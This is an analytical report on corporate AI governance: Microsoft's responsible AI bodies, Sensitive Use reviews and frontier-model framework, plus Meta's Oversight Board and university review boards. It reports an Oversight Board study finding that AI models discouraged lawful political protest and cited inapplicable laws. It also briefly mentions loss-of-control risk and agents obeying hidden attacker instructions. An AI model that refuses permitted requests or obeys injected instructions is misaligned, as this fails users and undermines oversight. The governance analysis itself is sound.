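Below the Council, responsibility follows Microsoft's ordinary management structure. Each division has a corporate vice president who must make sure it follows the company's AI policies. In 2025 Microsoft described these vice presidents as "accountable executives" who usually report to an executive vice president. A division lead runs the programme day to day and keeps the vice president informed. Each organisation within the division has one or more lead champions, who coordinate the other champions.

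Champions are the part of the system that most engineers will meet. According to the older training page, managers nominate them to advise colleagues in addition to their full-time jobs. They spread knowledge of the rules, help teams apply them and pass on difficult questions. Microsoft described their role as informing decision-makers "instead of policing".

At least some champions have since gained a formal part in reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated page that was online in January 2026, describes how this works in Microsoft Digital, the company's IT organisation. Champions there review impact assessments, and engineers register each project in an internal tool and name the champion who should review it. The organisation had more than 80 AI projects under way, including an agent that gives employees the campus restaurant menus. Its experience may not apply to products that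 Microsoft sells, where a delay can cost revenue.

Suppose that, six weeks before launch, a champion on the invented dictation team thinks the product's fairness target is too lenient, and the product manager disagrees. The champion can then go to the lead champion, the division lead and finally the vice president, but all three work in the division that wants to launch. She can also contact the Office of Responsible AI, which does not depend on the product's success. The Council could settle a general disagreement about such targets, but it might not meet again until after the launch.

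#### The board of directors

Microsoft has given two different accounts of whom the Office reports to. *Responsible AI* says the Office reports "into" the board of directors, while Crampton wrote in 2023 that she reported to Smith. Both can be true if the Office provides information to the board but Smith manages its head. The difference matters because a manager can usually influence an employee's pay, budget and career, while someone who receives a quarterly briefing may not.

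The transparency reports fit this explanation. In 2025 Microsoft said that the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee regularly received progress reports and gave guidance. In 2026 it said that the committee and the company's responsible AI leaders were in regular contact, which was intended to make progress visible and bring AI into wider discussions of strategy and risk. Microsoft did not describe the committee as approving products in either year, or say whether directors learn how many cases reviewers refused and how often an executive went ahead despite a refusal. If directors don't receive that information, they could follow the programme's growth and still miss a serious failure.

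### Aether's present status

In 2020 Microsoft presented Aether and the Office as the two bodies through which it put its principles into practice. By 2025 it listed Aether as one of several expert teams in the wider responsible AI community, alongside Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to find weaknesses. Microsoft did not name Aether in the main text of its 2026 transparency report, but explained in a footnote that Aether's committee and working groups still provided scientific and engineering expertise.

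The committee may still exist despite this decline in prominence. *Aether Committee* was still online in August 2026 and describes it in the present tense, but the page is undated, and the latest study identifiable on it is of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Horvitz was still Microsoft's chief scientific officer in February 2026, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). Aether may still advise executives privately, or it may have become largely inactive.

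The Office's programme on emerging technologies now does some of Aether's former work. It studies new capabilities before formal rules exist, as a Laser study might once have done. This overlap could explain why Aether has become less visible, although Microsoft has not said that the programme replaced it.

### How independent these bodies are

Apart from the directors, the members of these bodies are Microsoft employees. Smith has been unusually central to the system, as a co-founder of Aether, Crampton's manager and a co-leader of the Council. Scott, the Council's other leader, is also executive vice president of AI. Their seniority gives the programme influence that a small ethics team would struggle to get. But it also means that a reviewer who wants to stop an important product may have to persuade people whose job is to make Microsoft's AI business succeed.

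The same conflict exists further down. A corporate vice president has to follow the Standard while meeting the division's deadlines and commercial goals. One champion in Microsoft Digital is also a senior product manager there, and so may have to judge work by close colleagues. For sensitive or generative AI projects, experts from the Office and from the security and privacy teams join the assessment, which makes it less dependent on the division's staff. For other projects, the division's staff may be the only reviewers.

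Crampton defended this arrangement in 2023, arguing that no single team or discipline could uphold the company's principles alone and that Microsoft had copied the approach from its privacy, security and accessibility programmes. Engineers are more likely to find a problem early if someone nearby knows what to look for. At the time, nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. The company had recently closed its separate Ethics & Society team after moving some of its members into product teams.

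This is a strong argument for putting experts inside product groups, but a weaker one for letting those groups control the final review. Engineers could get advice from a champion they know while someone outside the division decides whether the product is ready. Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviews come closer to this model because the Office runs them. They would be more independent still if the Office's head could take a disputed case directly to the board, and if only the board could dismiss her. Microsoft has not said that either protection exists.

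Even the board is not fully separate from management. Nadella was both chairman and chief executive in 2023, so he led the board that oversaw him. Microsoft's transparency reports do not list the members of the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which makes it harder to judge how far his dual role affects the committee's work on AI.

Outsiders contribute information but do not appear to make decisions. In the year before the 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that test AI systems for general risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe threats such as biological and cyber weapons. It also held workshops with outside experts while rewriting the Standard. But Microsoft does not describe any outside member of the Council or the Office, or any external tester who can block a release.

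Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy and process to cover concerns about AI, which gives employees who distrust their own managers another way to raise them. This could help a champion whose division has not acted on her objections, but only if the people who investigate her report do not answer to the executives she is complaining about.

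## How a proposed use of AI is screened, reviewed and decided

Microsoft's reviewers see most proposed uses of AI only after somebody reports them. The team that wants to build or sell a system first assesses its risks. If the system could do serious harm, the team reports it to the Office of Responsible AI, whose specialists look for similar cases, consult other experts and set conditions. The hardest cases can go to senior executives.

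### From impact assessment to conditions

Every generative AI application at Microsoft starts with an impact assessment, according to Microsoft's 2024 transparency report. The team lists possible harms and ways to reduce them. It also considers whether any reasonably foreseeable use or misuse meets one of the three criteria for a Sensitive Use. Software that decides which court cases a judge hears first would qualify because it could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities. A factory safety alarm would qualify because its failure could cause significant physical or psychological injury, and computer vision in public spaces would qualify because it could restrict human rights such as the right to assemble.

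A use needs to meet only one criterion, and the reference to misuse makes all three broad. Microsoft's undated training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* has narrower and apparently older wording, which covers uses that might "directly result in the denial of consequential services", including jobs and loans. Under that wording, the company with the hiring tool could have argued that its program only ranks applicants and that recruiters reject them. That argument would fail under the current wording, because a low ranking can affect someone's chance of a job.

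Employees must report any use that meets one of the criteria. For example, the team developing Copilot for Security, which helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, noticed while assessing the product's impact that it might be a Sensitive Use. They reported it early in development with help from their champion. The Sensitive Uses team confirmed that it was one and helped identify the risks. One risk was that analysts might come across offensive material in the data they were investigating. An ordinary filter could have hidden evidence from them, so the developers made the product show such material when an analyst asked for it.

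The next step is to look for precedent. According to the training module, a champion checked whether earlier cases provided guidance. If they did not, or if the new case needed more expertise, the champion took it to Aether's Sensitive Uses group. According to more recent accounts, the Sensitive Uses team has taken over much of this work. The team includes engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and it brings particularly high-impact cases to a Sensitive Uses Panel with further experts in human rights, privacy and security.

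In 2024 Microsoft described a risk that reviewers had encountered, which was that a chatbot built to answer questions about workplace benefits might invent answers about an employee's performance if nobody limited its topics. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that Microsoft released in 2026 to send emails and manage calendars, refuses to evaluate individual employees. Microsoft does not say that the earlier cases led to this restriction, but reviewers can preserve such lessons by treating past decisions as precedent. They can also repeat a mistake this way if the original decision was wrong.

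A review ends with requirements for the project, which often go beyond those in the Responsible AI Standard, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). One example is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main risk was that it would add a finding that was not in the report or omit one that was. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the developers turned the feature off by default and kept each draft out of the patient's record until a radiologist had signed it off. More than 100 radiologists then tried it on 40,000 reports before wider release. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. This suggests the drafts were useful but does not establish that they were accurate, because tired radiologists may also accept bad ones.

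If experts cannot settle a case, it can go to senior executives, but it is unclear which body now makes the final decision.

### Restricted and unsupported uses

A sensitive use can still go ahead. Microsoft has a stricter category, the *restricted use*, which is subject to specific limits, typically on development or deployment. The Office of Responsible AI decides which uses belong in it and updates it periodically. A restricted use is not always banned completely, but Microsoft cannot deploy another company's application for one.

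In its impact assessment, a team identifies *unsupported uses*, which are uses it can foresee but did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. The label is mainly a warning, since a customer can buy a system for one purpose and use it for another.

The dictation program from earlier could fall into all three categories. If its developers tested it only on office meetings, transcribing police interviews would be an unsupported use. It would also be a sensitive use, because an error in a transcript could affect a suspect's legal status. It would be a restricted use only if the Office had set a specific rule prohibiting or limiting it.

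### Face recognition for traffic stops and prisons

The training module describes a law enforcement agency that asked Microsoft to develop a face recognition system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses for review. A champion, the Office and the sales team assessed the risks with the customer, then sent the cases to Aether's Sensitive Uses group, which considered each one separately.

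The group decided that Microsoft should not support the traffic stops. It thought the technology and the wider system around it were too immature to prevent serious harm when the software made a mistake. Police would use it in uncontrolled conditions, where a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. Microsoft also cites research in which AI was more likely to misidentify women and minorities, who could therefore be detained more often. Microsoft explained this to the customer, who dropped the idea.

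Microsoft does not make it entirely clear what the group refused. It first describes the purpose as checking drivers' identities, but later as identifying "persons of interest". Software might check an identity by comparing a driver with the photograph on one licence, but to find a wanted person it would have to compare the driver with everyone on a watch list. If each comparison had a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, checking a licence would rarely produce one, but searching a list of 10,000 people would produce an average of one false match per innocent driver. The group's concern about wrongful arrests is much stronger in the second case.

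The group agreed to support both prison uses, but only as a proof of concept, a limited trial to test whether the system worked. It required appropriate human control, training for prison staff, and regular feedback between Microsoft and the customer. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. Microsoft does not explain why it considered prisons more acceptable, although a prison is more controlled and has a known population. It also does not discuss whether prisoners could refuse to take part, a serious omission for a review concerned with human rights.

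This is still the most detailed published example of a Sensitive Use review in which Microsoft declined part of a sale. The experts split the request into parts, accepted only some of them, and gave reasons. But Microsoft chose the case as a teaching example and does not name the customer or give a date. The customer also gave way, so we can't tell whether Microsoft would have held to its decision if the buyer had insisted or a sales executive had objected.

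### Other refusals and limits on sales

Microsoft says in the same module that reviewers have sometimes advised teams not to proceed with a project, because the company could not deliver it in line with its principles. It does not identify those projects. The traffic-stop case may be one of the two face recognition sales that Amnesty International credited Microsoft with turning down, but Microsoft does not confirm this in the module.

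Other limits apply before anyone proposes a particular project. Microsoft sells some of its AI services only to approved customers and partners. In 2025 these included face recognition, software that creates a custom synthetic voice, and full control over the content filters for OpenAI's models. Customers may have to register their intended use and get it approved. Government agencies must meet strict criteria to use face recognition, and no customer may use a synthetic voice to impersonate a political figure in a way that could mislead the public.

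Limits like these are easier to apply consistently than case-by-case advice, because they apply even when a salesperson does not recognise that a customer's plan is dangerous. They still depend on customers describing their plans truthfully, and those plans can change after approval.

### How many cases the reviewers handle

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft had more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, or almost two per working day, and nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, or about ten per working day. Some products were probably in both groups.

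These numbers are consistent with careful review. If each generative AI review took an expert four hours and each Sensitive Use case took forty, the year's work would total about 28,000 hours, or roughly 16 full-time jobs. Microsoft had more than 540 people in its responsible AI community in early 2025, over half of them full time, although it did not say how many were reviewers. The workload would be a problem only if a small part of that community did all the reviews, or if reviews took much longer than in this example.

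Generative AI reviews have grown much faster than Sensitive Use reviews. In 2024 employees submitted 396 Sensitive Use cases and more than 1,300 generative AI cases. In the year to June 2026, there were about 14% more Sensitive Use cases than in 2024 and nearly twice as many generative AI cases. One possible reason for the difference is that product teams now make many small changes to existing systems. Many cases in 2024 involved replacing the underlying model or adding languages. Some teams may also be failing to recognise Sensitive Uses, but the totals are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

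Some of the more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019 may not have received a full review, because the team first confirms whether a project meets the criteria, as it did with Copilot for Security. Microsoft uses "submissions", "cases" and "reviews" for the latest figures without explaining whether they differ.

More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents or other AI with some autonomy. Microsoft says one of them, Copilot Cowork, qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, although autonomy is not one of the three criteria. Microsoft does not say which criterion it met, but reviewers may have considered the harm an agent could do if an attacker gave it hidden instructions.

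Nearly 30% of the cases, or about 135, were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were in financial services. Refusals of these systems would be especially informative, because each would probably cost Microsoft revenue from an identifiable customer.

However, Microsoft gives no count of refusals, delays or changes in the chapters of its 2026 report on how it develops and uses AI, or in its accounts of the programme's cases in 2023 and 2024. A count of refusals alone could mislead, because the records might list the police agency's decision to give up on traffic stops as a withdrawal by the customer. A more useful table would separate cases that went ahead unchanged, went ahead with conditions, were delayed, or ended after reviewers objected. Microsoft could publish it without naming any customer.

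The company said in 2025 that it did not regard a growing number of cases as a success in itself, and that the number might level off or fall as the programme matured.

### Guidance and verification

In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes the purpose of its generative AI reviews in two ways. In the section on release decisions, it writes that teams submitted the nearly 2,500 cases "to receive guidance from experts". At the start of the same chapter, it describes a stronger purpose for central oversight, "to verify that risks have been appropriately addressed before release".

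An expert can advise a team by reading its plan and sending comments. To verify that the team has dealt with a risk, the expert also has to look at the results and decide whether they are good enough. Microsoft describes a process closer to verification for its image models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, in which assessment teams examined test results and safeguards at every release checkpoint. But Microsoft does not say whether the teams ever found the results or safeguards inadequate.

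In 2024, Microsoft said that senior experts could add "recommendations or requirements" before a launch. If they found gaps, they worked with product teams and those teams' leaders to agree on further safeguards. This is a reasonable way to solve most problems, but the company did not explain what would happen if the two sides failed to agree.

### Routing cases by questionnaire

Before experts look at a generative AI product, the short questionnaire described earlier determines which requirements apply to it. The accuracy of the result depends on well-written questions and honest answers.

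Suppose the team with the hiring tool has to answer this invented question: "Does the system make decisions about access to employment?" The product manager answers no, because a recruiter makes the final decision. The software then assigns the requirements for an ordinary office tool, so nobody asks the team to compare selection rates for men and women, and nobody reports a Sensitive Use. The manager answered honestly, but the question was badly written. If it had asked whether the system *influences* such decisions, the answer would have been yes.

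A mistaken "yes" would be less serious. It would create unnecessary work for the team, but a reviewer would probably notice the error. After a mistaken "no", the people best able to notice the error might never see the product. The product could also look compliant in internal records. Since September 2024, Microsoft has had a dashboard that tracks whether teams have completed their requirements, but this team could complete every requirement on the wrong list.

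The criteria for Sensitive Uses are difficult to turn into factual questions. A product manager knows whether a system generates images or remembers its users, but has to judge whether someone could foreseeably misuse it to restrict another person's rights, and may also want to launch quickly. Random checks by people outside the product team would help, particularly for products that the software had placed in the lowest category. Microsoft does not say how its quality controls work or how many wrong answers they have found. Even a 1% error rate would mean that about 25 of the latest year's 2,500 cases were sent to the wrong review route.

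### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to go further. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The assessments covered all kinds of product changes, including updates to algorithms and safety features. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before a team could release it to billions of users.

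Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision", which listed the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would then verify that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, for instance if they involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback, but human review would no longer be the default. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews of sensitive subjects such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

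Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. In an interview described in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said that the reporting had mischaracterised the plan and that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people would write rules in advance, for example about when a product must delete data, and software would apply them. The software would send to a person any problems it flagged and any subjects the rules did not cover.

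Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two accounts agree on much of the procedure. They differ mainly on whether a human makes the decision. Someone who writes a rule about deleting data has made a decision, and software may well apply that rule more reliably than a busy reviewer would. But the rule's writer has not looked at the particular product and cannot notice a danger the rule doesn't cover.

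The more important disagreement is about who can send a case to a human. According to the documents, product teams largely made that choice. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily judge them on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Sherman's description suggests that the software would catch difficult cases whatever the team wanted. Both accounts could be true, but the software can catch those cases only if the questionnaire collects the information it needs.

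Some automation is hard to avoid at this scale. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought it could reduce duplicated work as long as people checked the system. The critics were mostly predicting harm, and several were anonymous, so their comments do not show that the new reviews were worse. Meta could provide better evidence by publishing how often its audits reversed an automated decision.

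In October 2025, Meta told employees in its risk division that it was cutting jobs because of advances in automation, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number of cuts at more than 100. With fewer reviewers, Meta would find it harder to go back to manual review if the automated system missed something important.

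Microsoft's published process is more cautious than this. Its software assigns requirements, but experts still gave guidance on nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, and Microsoft does not say that any of those products could launch on an automated decision alone. Both companies still rely on product teams to describe their own work accurately at the start.

### Who decides on the most capable models

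Microsoft has a separate process for its most advanced models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Three are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. The February 2026 update added the other two, harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

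Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It repeats these tests at several points from early training to deployment, and at least every six months for models covered by the framework. If a model shows frontier capabilities, experts check for dangerous ones and rate the risk of each as low, medium, high or critical. They try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it extra tools or further training.

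| Risk level | What the model can do on its own | What Microsoft must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Follow its ordinary AI rules |
| Medium | Software tasks that take a person a few hours, with human help when complex errors occur | Follow its ordinary AI rules |
| High | A range of general tasks that take a person several days, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level | Review the model further and add safeguards before deployment |
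| Critical | All the work of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Review the model further and add safeguards before deployment |

After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again. The risk must then be rated low or medium, and if the company cannot reduce it enough, it must pause development and deployment until it can. This is much stricter than the fairness goal in the 2022 Standard, under which a product could go on sale after missing its target.

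The Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation. The people who prepare the recommendation must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that its safeguards and documentation allow a secure deployment. The officers must also assess whether those people made a good-faith attempt to discover what the model could do.

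The framework does not name these officers or set a minimum rank for a delegate. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott seem likely because they lead the Responsible AI Council, but Microsoft does not confirm this. Internal auditors and the board of directors oversee the process, but the board does not have to approve each model.

The framework gives the officers no explicit power to release a model with a high rating, so its release may depend on whether they think the evidence supports a lower one. A disagreement over whether a model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker could decide whether Microsoft sells it or stops working on it. Internal experts who are independent of the development team choose when to bring in outside evaluators, but the officers still make the decision.

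They have even less to guide them on loss of control and harmful manipulation. As of February 2026, Microsoft had not set risk levels for either capability and was still researching how to test for them before deployment.

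## What makes a review advisory or binding

Reviewers' power to stop a product can come from the company's own rules, a contract with an outside body, or the law. A company can change its own rules when it likes, but it needs the other side's agreement to change a contract and has to persuade legislators or regulators to change the law. Microsoft's rule for its most advanced models is formally binding, because a model with a high risk rating has to wait until the rating comes down. But Microsoft wrote the rule and chooses the officers who apply it.

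### Six questions to ask of any review

"Advisory" and "binding" are rough labels, and many real bodies have some features of both. Six questions give a more exact picture.

1. Is the review compulsory? A team that can choose whether to submit its product can also avoid a reviewer who might refuse it. Microsoft employees must report a Sensitive Use, although they first have to recognise one.
2. Does work stop until the reviewers approve? Without a release gate, the hiring tool's automatic rejection feature could go on sale while the reviewers were still reading the file.
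3. Who can override the result, and must they give reasons? It is easier for a head of sales to overrule reviewers by phone than to sign an explanation that the directors will read.
4. Who appoints, pays and removes the reviewers? Someone who depends on the head of a product for her next promotion may approve it even if her vote is formally final.
5. Who can rewrite the rules? A company that loses an argument under its current standard can weaken the standard, or take that kind of case away from the reviewers.
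6. Does anyone publish the result? Outsiders can't criticise a company for ignoring a refusal they have never heard of.

A binding review can still be weak, for instance if teams are not required to request it or if the reviewers fear for their jobs. An advisory body can have considerable influence if it publishes its advice and managers cannot easily remove its members.

### Contracts and company rules

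Schuett and colleagues argue that an ethics board's power to bind a company depends mainly on its legal structure. An external board is a separate legal entity, so it can make its decisions enforceable by signing a contract with the company. The contract can set a penalty for ignoring a decision and define when the company's directors may overrule one. Even then, the board cannot force the company to obey. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, so a company that expected to earn $500 million from a product might pay a $10 million penalty and launch it anyway.

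An internal board has no such contract. Its members are employees, and senior managers control its membership and can disband it. Schuett and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Nobody would enforce them, since a company has no reason to sue itself.

An internal review can still be binding under the company's own rules, but those rules bind staff much more firmly than leaders. The company can set up its release system to reject any product without a recorded approval, and can discipline an engineer who bypasses it. The chief executive can order an exception or have the system changed, so for her a refusal is closer to advice that is awkward to reject.

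Some design choices can reduce this weakness. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board choose its own new members, because a company that makes every appointment can gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. A decision the company disliked should never be a reason for removal. Funding should come through a trust or another indirect route, so that the company cannot use the next payment as leverage. An essay in Lawfare proposes similar protection for people inside AI companies, modelled on the safeguards for independent US government agencies. These measures make it harder to punish reviewers but do not give them a veto.

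Voting rules also affect how much power a board has. If a ten-member board needs seven votes to refuse a product, the product can launch with six members opposed. If the board instead needs seven votes to approve the product, four opponents can stop it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold can leave a board unable to adopt some decisions. They also warn that a board that can meet urgently only at the company's request may be unable to respond to an emergency.

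Even a board with a veto needs good information to use it well. The company may, deliberately or not, withhold facts, delay them, or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine several sources of information, and expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions in practice, Meta's Oversight Board. OpenAI has since given a committee of its directors the power to delay a release.

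### Meta's Oversight Board and its rulings on posts

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that Facebook was then in crisis over privacy scandals and allegations that it was involved in human rights abuses and electoral interference.

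Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff (Oversight Board, *How We Are Governed*) and has contracts with the Board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who currently include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former IBM executive. The Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). Members serve three-year terms, which they can renew twice. Meta says that it cannot fire them and that its current and former employees may not join.

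A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post must first exhaust the company's appeals. Under the rules Lawfare described, the user then had 15 days to petition the Board, which could not consider content that was illegal in a relevant country. Meta can also refer cases. The Board selects those that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Its members then decide whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments, and uphold or overturn the company's decision.

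Meta's Oversight Board issues full rulings, short rulings on cases where Meta has already reversed its decision, and rapid rulings in urgent situations. All three kinds are binding, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, out of millions of requests.

It is unclear whether a court would enforce a ruling by Meta's Oversight Board. The Stanford law professor Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, writes that the rulings "technically bind no one" and have force only for as long as Meta agrees. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Schuett and colleagues, who call the Board's decisions binding, which they define as legally enforceable. Meta says it has publicly committed to abide by the decisions, which is closer to Douek's account. The difference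 would matter if Meta refused to carry out a ruling, but according to Aswad and colleagues, it has so far kept its promise.

The rulings are also narrow. The Board usually considers a post that Meta has already removed or left up, so it corrects past decisions and does not approve releases in advance. Meta has slightly widened the Board's scope beyond single posts. In June 2026, the Board made its first ruling on a permanently disabled account, according to Particle.news' *Oversight Board Upholds Instagram Ban and Calls Out Failures*. It upheld Meta's ban on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted visual threats against a female journalist, but found that Meta had been slow to remove the threats.

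### The Board's policy recommendations

The Board can order Meta to remove a particular deepfake, but it can only recommend changes to the company's policy on deepfakes. A body with binding power over the policy could make those changes itself. The Board's earlier criticism of Meta's manipulated media policy led the company to adopt new rules for labelling AI content (Engadget, *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*). The Board later urged Meta to invest in better tools for detecting such content. In September 2026 it still considered Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

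Meta must respond to each Oversight Board recommendation within 60 days, but it can reject the recommendation or defer a decision. When the Board asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate speech rules, Meta replied that it was still "assessing feasibility". It also declined to commit to three other recommendations in the case, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. One was to identify how its policy changes might harm the rights of LGBTQIA+ people, including minors.

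Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Oversight Board by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) say that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* describes this more loosely as Meta "implementing" about 75%, although the figure includes recommendations that Meta accepted only in part.

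Adoption can also take a long time. Meta's appendix on its progress in the second half of 2025 lists 73 recommendations on policy and enforcement. Meta had completed 13, was working on 47, classed 12 as long-term and planned no further updates on the remaining one. The list probably leaves out recommendations that Meta had finished earlier, so it doesn't contradict the 75%, but much of the accepted work was still unfinished.

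Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, a change Aswad and colleagues credit to the Oversight Board. Since early 2025, Meta has also been able to offer people a short educational exercise in place of a penalty for a first minor violation. Aswad and colleagues say the Board had urged it to find alternatives to penalties for less severe violations. Meta also made its notices more specific when it removes posts after a government reports them as illegal. According to Turner, the rate at which it notified users rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

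Douek accepts that the Board has achieved meaningful reforms and independence, which many sceptics had not expected. She objects that it tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations without measuring whether users are better off. She also argues that it has often avoided a definitive answer in the hardest cases, which Meta set it up to decide. The Oversight Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, concludes that binding rulings combined with public answers to recommendations work in practice. The 75% figure is good evidence that Meta takes the recommendations seriously, but weak evidence of how much they help users.

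### Who pays for the Board and who can change its rules

Meta committed $130 million when it launched the Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Reuters put the next commitment at $35 million or more a year until 2027, but Tolomia (2026), also citing Reuters, gives a minimum of $30 million a year in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

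In May 2026 the Board announced that Meta would fund it through 2028. The Board did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost cites a Reuters figure of $13 million, less than half of either annual minimum. Engadget reported in spring 2026 that Meta had paid only half of the 2028 funding while the two sides discussed the Board's future.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. The Board's budget for 2029, however, depends on Meta's willingness to pay again. Board members who want the institution to survive therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though none of them can lose a seat over a decision.

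Meta also controls the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules. It had sometimes asked the Board for advice on major policy changes, but did not this time. The Board criticised the changes publicly in April 2025 but could not reverse them. It could still rule on individual posts, but had to judge some of them against weaker policies. Its members can also appeal to international human rights law, which Meta cannot rewrite, though Douek finds that they have applied it superficially.

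### The Board's offer to AI companies

The Board has tried to extend its work to AI companies, which would require Meta to approve changes to the Board's governing documents. It began talks with Meta in autumn 2025, but Meta had not agreed as of spring 2026. According to Engadget's source, some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with the Board.

In July 2026 the Board went ahead with its own study, asking ten AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, for help with political criticism such as protest materials and satire. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech than against those that permit it. They often cited local laws, although the researchers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*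 noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, which had no formal way to influence the companies it had tested.

The Oversight Board followed this on October 1 with an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the Board called for oversight bodies that have diverse members, do not work in isolation, and are independent of the companies they oversee.

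Yoshino and Lemos set out more detailed conditions in July. They want AI companies to create independent bodies with irrevocable funding and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. These bodies would publish their decisions with reasons, and companies would have to respond publicly to both their binding decisions and their advice. The Board meets most of these conditions, so its members are recommending a model they already know and have an interest in spreading.

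Meta may not want members of its Oversight Board to advise its competitors in AI, because it has briefed them on the inner workings of its moderation systems. Critics also say the Board is too slow, since its decisions can take months. An AI company might have replaced a model before the Board finished reviewing it.

The subject matter also differs. Meta can restore a deleted post, but a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and a hidden flaw may affect millions of conversations before anyone appeals. The Board's members are mostly experts in free speech and human rights, which would not qualify them to judge a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that moderating content differs from governing AI, but argue that the same structures can constrain private power in both. This is probably true of funding and terms of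 office. An appeals body, however, would suit disputes over a banned account or a chatbot's refusal to discuss politics much better than a decision to release a model.

### Review boards for research on people

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) examines proposed research on people, such as a drug trial or a psychology experiment. Many IRBs are part of the university or hospital whose researchers they judge, and the institution appoints the members. They still have more power than a typical internal committee because federal regulations known as the Common Rule require an IRB's approval for most research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration has similar requirements for trials of drugs and medical devices.

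Under the Common Rule, university officials may stop a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. The IRB must give written reasons when it refuses a study and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend research that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. It must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution.

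A company cannot easily make its own review body's decisions legally binding, but a government can, by making the body's approval a condition of funding or of permission to sell. For example, a university that ignored its institutional review board (IRB) would risk its federal research money as well as its reputation. A software company that tests a chatbot on its own users, with its own money, usually falls outside the IRB rules.

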